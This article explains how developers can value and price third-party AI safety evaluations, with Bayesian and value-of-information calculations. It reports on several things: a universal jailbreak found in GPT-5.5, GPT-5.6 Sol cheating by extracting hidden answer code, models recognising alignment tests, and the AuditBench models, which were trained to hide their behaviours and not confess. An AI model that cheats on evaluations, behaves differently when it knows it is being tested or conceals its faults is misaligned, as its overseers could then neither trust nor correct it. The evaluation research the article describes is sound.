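# Buying third-party AI safety evaluations: what they are worth to a developer and how they are priced

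## What a developer buys when it pays for an outside safety evaluation

A third-party safety evaluation is a test or review of an AI model by an outside organisation (the evaluator) rather than the company that built the model and decides whether to release it (the developer). Some evaluators are private research organisations, such as METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive or work against the people running them. Others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the field's specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced models.

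Developers hire outside evaluators for their independence and skill. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists among the main difficulties in this area the conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model, and the information and skill the work requires. A developer with no safety testers lacks both independence and the skill to look for dangerous behaviour.

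### The decision the result has to inform

A developer can release the model, hold it back, or fix it and then release it. Holding it back means giving up revenue, perhaps for good. Fixing it might mean training it further, adding a filter on its answers or removing a feature, and the resulting model will differ slightly from the one the evaluator tested. There are also options in between, such as a limited release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released that model family as a limited preview to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the following weeks.

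Developers do fix problems that outside evaluators find. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety issues before release, which developers then addressed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the same two institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems". In a more direct case, from May 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic had hired Apollo to examine that version for sabotage; *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Anthropic later released a different version of Claude Opus 4 from the one Apollo had examined.

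Fixing a problem takes time, and there is often little available. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A developer that commissions a test for the week of its launch can't in practice fix what the test finds unless it is willing to delay the launch.

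### What is on sale

The products differ in the question they answer, and a good result on one question can leave the others wide open.

Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a competent person could get a model to do something dangerous. Evaluators set the model tasks in, say, virology or computer intrusion and score its work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of GPT-5 that covered long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave some of these evaluators versions with fewer safeguards, because refusals hide what a model can do. The score depends heavily on how much effort goes into the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which the UK institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million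 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget, so a score of this kind is a lower bound on the model's ability.

In red teaming, or adversarial testing, the evaluator attacks a model's safeguards. It takes the version customers will use, with the safeguards switched on, and tries to get harmful help from it. The UK institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden answers across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They had also built their own software to continue the attack over many turns, and an evaluator who tried only simple prompts might have reported that the safeguards held.

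Other evaluators study a model's propensity, meaning how it behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave. Propensity is separate from capability, since a model may be able to deceive its users and never do so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. Evaluators are "embedded" when they work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, although researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the access in OpenAI's programme is much narrower than that. Methods for testing propensity are also the least settled, and OpenAI's playbook expressly leaves open how outsiders should do it.

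Expert probing relies more on judgement than on scores. OpenAI asked subject-matter experts to devise biological scenarios and work through them with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using a variant of the model that answers any request, harmful or not. The experts then rated how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This gives the developer structured opinions about realistic use, which a fixed list of questions might not produce.

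The last product is a check on the developer's own safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers (those building the most capable models), says an outsider can rerun the developer's tests, examine whether the tests measure what they should, or follow the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. OpenAI chose to have outsiders review its method for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download and modify. The company had trained the model towards dangerous uses to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise it instead, changed the procedure in response, and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down. More recently, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's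 internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes organising all embedded work around verifying or falsifying developers' claims.

### How a result changes a risk estimate

Whichever product it buys, the developer has some view of the model's safety before the result and should have a different one afterwards. Decision theory expresses such views as probabilities, which here mean degrees of belief. A model is either safe to release or it isn't, so a 5% chance that it is unsafe measures how strongly the developer suspects that it is, given what the developer knows. The probability before any testing is called the starting risk estimate, or prior, written *p*, and the probability after the result is called the updated risk estimate, or posterior.

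Bayes' rule connects the two. It uses the test's detection rate *s*, the probability that it flags an unsafe model, and its false alarm rate *f*, the probability that it flags a safe one. Suppose that *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.1 and the developer initially sees a 5% chance that its model is unsafe (all three numbers are invented for easy arithmetic). Out of 1,000 models that look the same to the developer as this one, 50 are unsafe, and the test sorts the 1,000 as follows.

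| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Test passes the model | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If the test flags the model, the developer knows that it is one of the 135, of which 40 are unsafe, so the updated estimate is 40/135, or about 30%. If the model passes, the estimate falls to 10/865, about 1.2%. In symbols, the estimate after a flag is

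*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

and the estimate after a pass has the same form, with 1 − *s* in place of *s* and 1 − *f* in place of *f*.

In this example, safe models outnumber unsafe ones by nineteen to one, so a test that catches 80% of unsafe models will flag more safe models than unsafe ones even if its false alarm rate is modest. A flagged model is therefore less than 50% likely to be unsafe, though people often expect the figure to be 80%.

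### Two ways for a test to be wrong

The ten unsafe models that passed are misses, and the 95 safe models that were flagged are false alarms. Both errors are possible in any evaluation, so a result is evidence about whether a model is safe but not a guarantee either way.

OpenAI's playbook lists the usual causes of misleading results. A capability test can miss a danger because the model refused the tasks, the evaluator gave it poor tools or too small a budget, or some tasks were unsolvable as written. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. A test can also overstate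 a capability if the model saw the answers in its training data or found a shortcut that earns the marks without the skill.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one such problem can change a result. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if they were left out. If a developer had decided beforehand to flag any estimate above 100 hours, the model would have passed or been flagged depending on how the cheating was scored. METR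 regarded none of the figures as robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend in AI capabilities.

Even a well-run evaluation can miss dangers. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst failure an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many more people are trying. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before public release is too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is still training the model or using it internally. If the developer updates the model after the test, the result, strictly speaking, applies only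 to the earlier version.

### When a result is worth nothing

An imperfect test can still be well worth buying if one of its possible results would lead the developer to act differently. If no result could change the developer's own release decision, the test is worth nothing for that decision, however accurate or interesting its findings.

Suppose that in the example, releasing the model gains the developer $10m if it is safe and loses $90m if it is unsafe, while holding it back earns nothing. The two choices are equally good at a risk estimate of 10%, because a 90% chance of gaining $10m exactly offsets a 10% chance of losing $90m. The developer does better on average by releasing the model if the estimate is below this release threshold, and by holding it back if the estimate is above it.

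A developer that starts at 5% would release without a test. A flag would raise its estimate to 30% and stop the release, so the test can change its decision. A developer that starts at 1% would also release, but a flag would raise its estimate only to about 7.5%, and it would still release. A developer that starts at 60% would hold the model back, and a pass would lower its estimate only to 25%, which is still far too high to release. For the developers at 1% and 60%, the test has no value for the release decision, even if it is free. Finding its value to the developer at 5% takes a further calculation.

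A test can be worth buying even if it comes back clean and the launch goes ahead as planned. The developer at 5% bought protection against a launch that a flag would have stopped, and it had that protection whether or not the test raised a flag.

More results matter when the developer can fix the problems they reveal. The developer at 1% would ignore a flag with no details, but it might well act on a report that describes a particular jailbreak and how to close it, if the fix is cheap. So a detailed report can be worth paying for even when the verdict alone is not. An evaluation may also be worth money for reasons outside the release decision, such as a customer or regulator wanting to see one.

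### Buyers with testers and buyers without

Nearly all the public evidence about these purchases comes from frontier companies that have their own testers. Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and concentrated in a few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have standing relationships with evaluators, while participation by Meta, Mistral and xAI has varied more. The Frontier Model Forum assumes a buyer with its own testers when it states that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work.

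For a developer with its own testers, an outside result adds to a large body of existing evidence. When METR could not rely on its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, it could fall back on test scores and incident reports that OpenAI had shared. A developer without testers has no such evidence, so it stands to learn more from the same evaluation, but there is little to fall back on if the evaluation goes wrong.

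A small developer also needs a different kind of evaluation. A check of its own claims is of little use if it has run no tests and made no claims. The closest match is what the Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders supply expertise or capacity that the developer lacks. Even then, the Forum expects the developer to have an internal team that can explain the system to the evaluators and work with them. OpenAI gives its evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models and, where necessary, a model variant that does not refuse requests. A small developer may have neither, and may have to pay the evaluator to produce them.

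The developer then has to find a willing evaluator. Evaluators are scarce enough to choose their work, and Brundage and colleagues report that they choose partly by how risky a system seems and partly by how much they expect to learn from it. This puts a small company with an unremarkable model at a disadvantage. Developers sometimes leave evaluators unnamed in their published safety reports, so that other companies cannot easily approach them. A small developer does benefit from coming later, because evaluators who have worked on the strongest models already know some of what to look for in weaker ones.

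## Calculating what one evaluation is worth

The developer that starts at a 5% risk would release its model without a test but hold it back if a test flagged it. The test is worth the average gain from that change of plan, which is what a correct flag saves minus what a false alarm costs, each weighted by its probability. No one seems to have published this calculation for a real AI safety evaluation. The dollar figures below are based on the example's invented payoffs, and a real developer would have to estimate its own payoffs.

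### The release threshold

Write *B* for what the developer gains by releasing a safe model and *L* for what it loses by releasing an unsafe one. Holding the model back earns nothing in either case. If the risk estimate is *p*, releasing earns on average

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is the same as *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*).

This falls in a straight line as the risk rises, from a gain of *B* when the model is certainly safe to a loss of *L* when it is certainly unsafe. It crosses zero, the payoff from holding back, at

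*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

With *B* at $10m and *L* at $90m, this gives the example's threshold of 10%. Only the ratio of *B* to *L* matters, so a developer with $1m to gain and $9m to lose has the same threshold. With $10m to gain and $990m to lose, the threshold would be 1%.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) calls the point where two such lines cross the breakeven value. In one of its examples, a buyer must accept or reject a batch of parts without knowing what fraction are defective. A developer with an untested model is in much the same position.

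### What the test adds

A developer below the threshold releases by default, so a pass leaves its plan alone and only a flag matters. With probability *ps* the model is unsafe and the test flags it, which saves the developer *L*. With probability (1 − *p*)*f* the model is safe and the test flags it anyway, and the developer gives up *B* for nothing. The value of the test is therefore

*psL* − (1 − *p*)*fB*.

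At a starting risk of 5%, the test gives the developer a 4% chance of avoiding a $90m loss, which is worth $3.6m, and a 9.5% chance of forgoing a $10m gain, which costs $0.95m. The test is worth the difference, $2.65m.

Above the threshold the default is to hold back, and now it is the pass that matters. A safe model passes with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) and earns *B*, while an unsafe one slips through with probability *p*(1 − *s*) and costs *L*. The value becomes

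(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L*.

If the model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, releasing it only if it passes the test gives a 63% chance of gaining $10m and a 6% chance of losing $90m. The test is therefore worth only $0.9m, the expected gain of $6.3m less the expected loss of $5.4m. Its value is low because the developer would have avoided any loss by not releasing the model, and now relies on a test that misses one unsafe model in five.

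Either formula can give a negative result. At 1%, the first gives $0.72m less $0.99m, or −$0.27m, so a developer that acted on every flag would do worse on average than one that had never commissioned the test. But the developer can ignore the flag, in which case the test is worth zero. The test's value is therefore the formula's result or zero, whichever is larger.

### Where the value peaks and where it runs out

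Below the threshold, every extra percentage point of starting risk adds $0.73m to the value of the test. Above it, every extra point takes away $0.27m. The two lines meet at *p*\*, and putting *p*\* into either formula gives the highest value the test can have:

(*s* − *f*) × *BL* / (*B* + *L*).

In the example, the peak value is 0.7 × $9m, or $6.3m. The peak is at 10% because releasing and holding back both earn zero on average there, so the developer has no good default and an outside opinion can help most. Further from 10% in either direction, the developer already has a fairly good idea of what to do.

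Setting each formula to zero gives the starting estimates beyond which the test is worthless. The lower limit is

*fB* / (*fB* + *sL*),

which is 1/73, or about 1.4%. The upper limit is

(1 − *f*)*B* / ((1 − *f*)*B* + (1 − *s*)*L*),

which is 9/27, or 33.3%. The developers at 1% and 60% both fall outside these limits.

Economists who model the purchase of information also find that a signal is worth less to a buyer who is already more certain. In Vaccari (2024), *Belief patterns with information processing*, people guess which of two states of the world is true and earn 1 if they are right. Two people differ only in their beliefs. One thinks the first state has a 39% chance of being true, and the other thinks it has a 78% chance. Each can buy a signal that is right 80% of the time. The first would pay up to about 0.19 and the second only about 0.02, so at a price of 0.10 only the first buys.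 *How to Sell Information Optimally* (Cai and Velegkas, 2020) works through a similar case with a signal that is right 70% of the time. That signal is worth nothing to anyone who already puts the chance of the first state below 30% or above 70%.

Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of an experiment from its value and call the result the expected net gain. If the test costs $0.5m, the net gain is $5.8m at the threshold and $2.15m at a starting risk of 5%. At 2% the test is worth $0.46m, slightly less than its price, so the developer should decline it. Buying the test makes sense at starting risks between 2.1% and 31.5%, only a slightly narrower range than if it were free. At a price of $5m, the range would shrink to between 8.2% and 14.8%.

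### An average that few buyers will see

The $2.65m is an average over very different outcomes. For the developer at 5%, the test has an 86.5% chance of changing nothing, a 9.5% chance of losing it a good launch, and a 4% chance of saving it $90m. A developer that judges the purchase by its outcome will usually conclude that it wasted its money.

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed in a 1967 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) that even perfectly accurate information can leave a company worse off. In his example, a company must bid for a contract and doesn't know what the work will cost. Learning the cost from a clairvoyant raises the company's average profit, because it can adjust its bid. But there is a 7 in 32 chance that the company ends up with less than if it had never asked, for instance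 because it bids low on a cheap job that a higher bid would also have won.

A developer can't examine an evaluation's results before deciding whether to buy them, because seeing them would already give it the information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) discusses this problem, which economists call the buyer's inspection paradox. The developer therefore has to compare the price with the average value of the results it might get.

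### The most that any test could be worth

A test that never erred would have *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. The two formulas then simplify to the value of perfect information, which is *pL* below the threshold and (1 − *p*)*B* above it.

| Starting risk | Choice without a test | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 | $0.9m |
| 2% | Release | $0.46m | $1.8m |
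| 5% | Release | $2.65m | $4.5m |
| 10% | Either | $6.3m | $9m |
| 30% | Hold back | $0.9m | $7m |
| 60% | Hold back | 0 | $4m |

The last column is useful because a developer can calculate it without knowing anything about the evaluator. If the starting risk is 1% and the quote is $1m, the evaluation isn't worth buying, however good it is.

Howard proposed this use of perfect information in *Information Value Theory*, a short 1966 paper in the same collection. He was reacting against attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to business decisions. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that, by this measure, news that you have lost everything on the stock market contains as much information as news that there is whale steak for supper, if the two events are equally likely. A decision maker also needs to know how much they could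 lose from each event.

The bidding company comes from the 1966 paper. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. If the unit is $1m, the company's best bid without further information is $1.25m, for an average profit of about $281,000. Knowing its own cost in advance would add about $10,000 to that. Knowing the rivals' lowest bid would instead add about $281,000. The range for the rivals' bid is only twice as wide as the range for the company's cost, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can do far more with that information. Howard concluded that the company should not hire cost accountants unless they charged a good deal less than the $10,000. He compared the clairvoyant to the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, which nobody can build but which sets a limit for real engines.

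Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate the value of perfect information differently, as the average cost of the mistakes that the decision maker would make by acting now, and reach the same ceiling. At 5%, the only possible mistake is to release an unsafe model, which costs an average of 5% of $90m, or $4.5m. With the test, mistakes cost an average of $0.9m from unsafe models that pass and $0.95m from safe models that the developer wrongly holds back. The total, $1.85m, is the gap between the two values in the table and the most that any further testing could be worth.

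### Which of two tests is better

Suppose a second evaluator offers a stricter test that catches 95% of unsafe models instead of 80%, but also flags 30% of safe ones instead of 10%. At a starting risk of 5%, this test is worth about $1.4m, compared with $2.65m for the original. At a starting risk of 30%, the stricter test is worth more than the original, at $3.55m compared with $0.9m.

A developer at 5% mostly expects its model to be safe, so false alarms are its main worry. By the formulas, one more percentage point of false alarms costs it $95,000, while one more point of detection gains it only $45,000. At the threshold the two count equally, which is why the peak value depends only on *s* − *f*. Above the threshold detection counts for more, since the developer is relying on a pass to justify a launch it would otherwise have called off. A developer inclined to release should therefore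 look for an evaluator with few false alarms, and a developer inclined to hold back should look for an evaluator that misses little. Cai and Velegkas note that, unlike buyers of simpler goods, buyers of information who hold different beliefs can disagree about which product is better, as well as about how much it is worth.

Sometimes developers can't disagree about which of two tests is better. In two papers, published in 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their beliefs and payoffs, exactly when adding noise to the first experiment's results could produce the second's. If an evaluator ran the original test and then replaced one result in five with a coin toss, the detection rate would fall to 74% and the false alarm rate would rise to 18%. No developer should prefer that version at the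 same price. Neither the original test nor the suspicious one is a noisier version of the other, so the choice between them depends on the buyer.

Blackwell's result also implies that a score is worth at least as much to a developer as the pass-or-flag verdict based on it, because the developer can always reduce the score to a verdict. The score is worth more if some scores would lead the developer to overrule the verdict.

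### When the developer can fix the model

So far the developer could only release the model or hold it back. Now suppose it can also spend $3m on a fix that always works, and then release. Fixing earns $10m less $3m, or $7m for certain, so it always beats holding back. The developer now only has to choose between fixing the model and releasing it as it is.

The earlier formulas still apply with new stakes. Releasing the model without fixing it saves $3m if it is safe. If it is unsafe, the developer loses $90m instead of earning $7m, which leaves it $97m worse off. The threshold is therefore 3/100, or 3%. A developer that sees a 10% chance that the model is unsafe is well above this threshold, so without any test it fixes the model and earns $7m.

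With the test, the developer can skip the fix if the model passes. There is an 81% chance that the model is safe and passes, in which case skipping the fix saves $3m, and a 2% chance that it is unsafe and passes, in which case skipping the fix costs $97m. The expected saving is $2.43m and the expected loss is $1.94m, so the test is worth $0.49m, down from $6.3m when there was no fix. If the test is priced at $0.5m, the developer should now turn it down. The developer still earns more by fixing the model without testing it than it could have earned with the test and no fix.

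A fix can also make testing more valuable. At a starting risk of 2%, the developer still releases by default, and the value of the test rises from $0.46m to about $1.26m. A flag now leads to a $3m repair instead of a cancelled launch, so false alarms cost much less.

The result at 10% also depends on the fix being reliable. If the fix worked only half the time, fixing the model without testing it first would earn $2m on average, and the test would be worth $4.3m.

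More importantly, most fixes require knowing what is wrong. A developer can drop a risky feature or block a whole subject without a diagnosis, but it can't patch a jailbreak that nobody has found. Suppose the $3m fix is possible only when the evaluator's report identifies the fault. The developer at 10% again has no good option without the evaluation. If it buys the evaluation, there is a 17% chance that the model is flagged, in which case the developer fixes it and earns $7m. If the model passes, the developer releases it. These outcomes contribute $1.19m and $6.3m to the expected value, and the full $7.49m is due to the evaluation.

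| Starting risk | No fix available | Fix works without a diagnosis | Fix needs the evaluator's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | $0.48m | $0.48m |
| 2% | $0.46m | $1.26m | $1.26m |
| 5% | $2.65m | $1.60m | $3.60m |
| 10% | $6.3m | $0.49m | $7.49m |
| 30% | $0.9m | 0 | $3.07m |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | $3.64m |

In the bottom row, a developer at 60% had no use for a verdict but should pay up to $3.64m for a diagnosis. Even a developer that is certain its model is unsafe, and so would gain nothing from perfect information about safety, should pay up to $5.6m for an 80% chance of finding a fault it can repair for $3m. The value of perfect information is a ceiling only when the developer's options stay the same, and a diagnosis adds the option of repairing the fault. Before signing, a developer should therefore find out whether the price includes enough detail to reproduce and repair what the evaluator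 finds.

### What the figures assume

The calculation assumes that losing a dollar is as bad as gaining one is good, however large the sums. Howard made the same assumption in the bidding example, but remarked that few decision makers would be content to look only at average returns. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $90m might regard that loss as 19 times as bad as a $10m gain is good, instead of nine times, which would lower its threshold to 5%. At a starting risk of 5%, the test would then be worth about $6.65m to the company, up from $2.65m. At a starting risk of 30%, it would be worth nothing. Caution therefore makes testing more valuable to a developer that was about to release and less valuable to one that was already holding back.

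*L* is also the developer's own loss, so it includes harm to other people only as far as the developer pays for that harm or cares about it. A developer that expects to escape most of the cost will value testing less than its users would.

A real model can be dangerous in several ways at once, and the values of separate evaluations don't always add up. In Howard's bidding example, knowing both the cost and the rivals' bid is worth about $302,000, some $10,000 more than the sum of their separate values. Similarly, a developer worried about both biological and hacking risks may need clean results on both to justify a launch.

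The model also assumes that the developer acts on what it learns. If launch pressure leaves the developer at 5% with only an even chance of stopping after a flag, the test is worth half as much, about $1.3m. The test's total cost is its price plus the cost of any delay it causes.

Finally, the formulas assume that the detection and false alarm rates are known. For a single test, the developer needs only its best average guess of each rate, because the test's value depends linearly on each. A test with even odds of catching either 60% or 100% of unsafe models is worth the same as one that is certain to catch 80%. But the average has to cover the unsafe models that the developer might have built, including any that would underperform on purpose.

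## Estimating the risk, the losses and the accuracy of the test

To use these formulas, a developer needs estimates of the starting risk *p*, the gain *B*, the loss *L*, and the test's detection rate *s* and false alarm rate *f*. Its sales plans should give it a fair idea of *B*. There is less evidence for the other four, but rough figures are often enough to make the right decision.

### A starting estimate without testers

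Published results for similar models are the cheapest evidence of risk. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on hacking tasks. Five models are too few to put the chance that the next one cheats at 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives 6/7, or about 86%. The developer then has to judge how often a model that cheats on such tasks would be unsafe to release in its own product.

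Results for similar models go out of date quickly. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models in a few months. A developer that builds on one of these models and relies on last year's results could start from the wrong figure.

If no comparable results exist, the developer can ask experts. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers and then revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes structured methods like this as standard in high-stakes fields such as nuclear regulation.

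*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a version of the method with nine cybersecurity experts over two rounds. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Experts tend to be less overconfident when they choose their own range and then say how confident they are in it. A model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses needed 50 such estimates from each expert, but a developer that only wants *p* can ask for far fewer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) ran a simulated panel of language models alongside the human one. Simulated panels are cheaper, but *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which their ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

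How the developer combines the experts' estimates can decide whether it buys the test. Suppose eight of nine experts put the risk at 1% and the ninth puts it at 40%. The test from the running example is worth nothing at the median estimate of 1%, but about $2.9m at the mean of 5.3%. If the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean in the formulas. It should first find out what the ninth expert knows, which is the purpose of the discussion between rounds.

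Asking for a range also shows whether the remaining uncertainty about *p* could change the decision. The test is worth its price when *p* is between 2.1% and 31.5%. If the experts' range is 3% to 20%, the developer can buy the test without a more precise estimate. If the range is 0.5% to 5%, the developer needs a more precise estimate, because part of the range is below 2.1%.

### What overconfidence costs

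Suppose the evidence supports a risk estimate of 10%, but the developer has only seen its model behave well in demonstrations and estimates 1%. At 1% the test appears worthless, so the developer releases the model without testing it. It forgoes a test worth $6.3m, or $5.8m after subtracting the price. It also expects to earn an average of $9m from the launch, when the evidence supports an average of zero.

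Overestimating the risk costs a developer much less than underestimating it, unless the overestimate is extreme. A developer that puts the risk at 10% when the evidence warrants 1% pays $0.5m for a test it doesn't need, then loses another $0.27m on average by acting on flags it should ignore. One that puts the risk at 60% when 10% is right will shelve the model without testing it, forgoing the same $6.3m as the overconfident developer.

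Smaller errors may cause no loss. A developer that estimates the risk at 5% when it is 10% still buys the test, releases after a pass and holds back after a flag, which is what it should do at 10%. So its estimate only needs to be accurate enough to fall on the right side of the limits.

An overconfident developer is unlikely to discover its mistake before launch, because it sees no reason to buy the test that might reveal it. Experimental evidence suggests that people buy too little information, even when it is cheap and they know how accurate it is.

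### An experiment on buying information

Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, recruited 3,200 people online to play the part of employers. Each participant had to decide whether each of five candidates was a top-half performer on a maths and science test. They knew from the start that a candidate had either a 40% or a 60% chance of being one, depending on the candidate's group. Half the participants could buy up to five signals about each candidate at 5 cents each, and the other half automatically saw all five. Each signal was right 75% of the time. One participant in ten received a bonus of $7 if they had judged a randomly chosen candidate correctly and 50 cents if they hadn't.

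The first signal was worth nearly 20 times its price. Following it instead of going only by the group figure would raise the chance of being right from 60% to 75%, and an extra 15 percentage points on a difference of $6.50 is worth about 98 cents. A buyer who updated by Bayes' rule and weighed each further signal this way would always have bought at least three.

The participants bought 2.3 signals on average. They bought fewer than three in 54% of cases and none in 25%. In about half of cases, the next signal was worth more than 50 cents when they stopped. Those who could choose misjudged 25% of candidates, compared with 16% for those who saw all five signals. Skipping signals didn't save them time, because the researchers set them a dull task for each one they skipped, and they took about three minutes longer on average.

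The people who bought no signal also tended to have worse starting estimates, so they had more to learn from one. An irrelevant comparison between groups had swayed their starting estimates about twice as much as it swayed those of people who went on to buy.

The experiment can't show how many firms buy too few evaluations, or how large the shortfall is. An evaluation costs far more than 5 cents and usually needs approval from several people, and nobody can tell the buyer that it is right exactly 75% of the time. Higher stakes might make a firm more careful than someone earning a few dollars online, but a launch date might make it less careful. The researchers also couldn't measure the mental effort of using each signal, so some participants may have had good reason to stop early. Still, a developer that feels it already knows enough should work out what the test is worth before trusting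 that feeling.

### Putting a figure on the losses

If an unsafe model causes harm after release, the developer may have to compensate victims, pay lawyers and fines, repair the model and win back customers. *L* includes whatever part of these costs the developer itself bears. Repair is easier if the model runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can change or withdraw it. The developer can't change or withdraw copies that people have downloaded, so *L* is likely to be higher if the model's weights are available for download. *L* excludes sales lost to a false alarm, which are already counted in *B*.

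Published estimates of these amounts for AI developers are hard to find, so the developer will have to use its own contracts, insurance quotes and sales forecasts. The delay caused by testing is easier to estimate. If waiting for the result costs $0.4m in sales and wages, the test costs $0.9m in all, and the lowest starting risk that justifies buying it rises from 2.1% to 2.6%.

A delay can also have benefits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a company that has built a model useful to both hackers and defenders. The company did best by giving defenders access first and everyone else later, even after counting the cost of waiting. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. A developer that can arrange a similar limited release may lose less by waiting than its sales forecast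 suggests.

The estimate of *L* matters because it sets the release threshold *p*\*. In the table, *B* stays at $10m, the test is the original one and the starting risk is 5%.

| Loss *L* from an unsafe release | Release threshold *p*\* | Choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | 20% | Release | $0.65m |
| $90m | 10% | Release | $2.65m |
| $190m | 5% | Either | $6.65m |
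| $490m | 2% | Hold back | $3.65m |
| $990m | 1% | Hold back | 0 |

The value of the test rises with the potential loss up to $190m and then falls, because above that point the developer would hold the model back even without a test. At $990m, a pass lowers the risk only to about 1.2%, which is still above the threshold for release. A developer facing that loss needs a more accurate test or a safer model. If it wrongly estimated *L* at $90m, it would buy the test, release the model after a pass and lose $1.35m on average, on top of the price of the test.

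### Asking an evaluator for its error rates

An evaluator can measure its detection rate on models with deliberately planted faults, but not in ordinary work, where nobody knows how many faults it missed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. They gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or faking solutions to programming problems, and trained it not to confess. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

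The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success also varied greatly with the models' training method, averaging 51.3% across the tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the running example, if the false alarm rate stayed at 10%, the test's peak value would be $4.3m at a detection rate of 58.0% and $1.1m at 22.2%.

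These figures don't predict how well a commercial evaluator would do. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it had to name the fault, which is harder than reporting that something is wrong. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally in training. The investigator also had ten guesses, which made success easier. The success rate was measured on faulty models, so it doesn't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound one.

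Planting a fault doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model qualified if it showed its supposed fault in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven qualified. An evaluator that reported nothing wrong with the other six might not have missed much, so the developer should ask how the evaluator confirmed that each fault was present.

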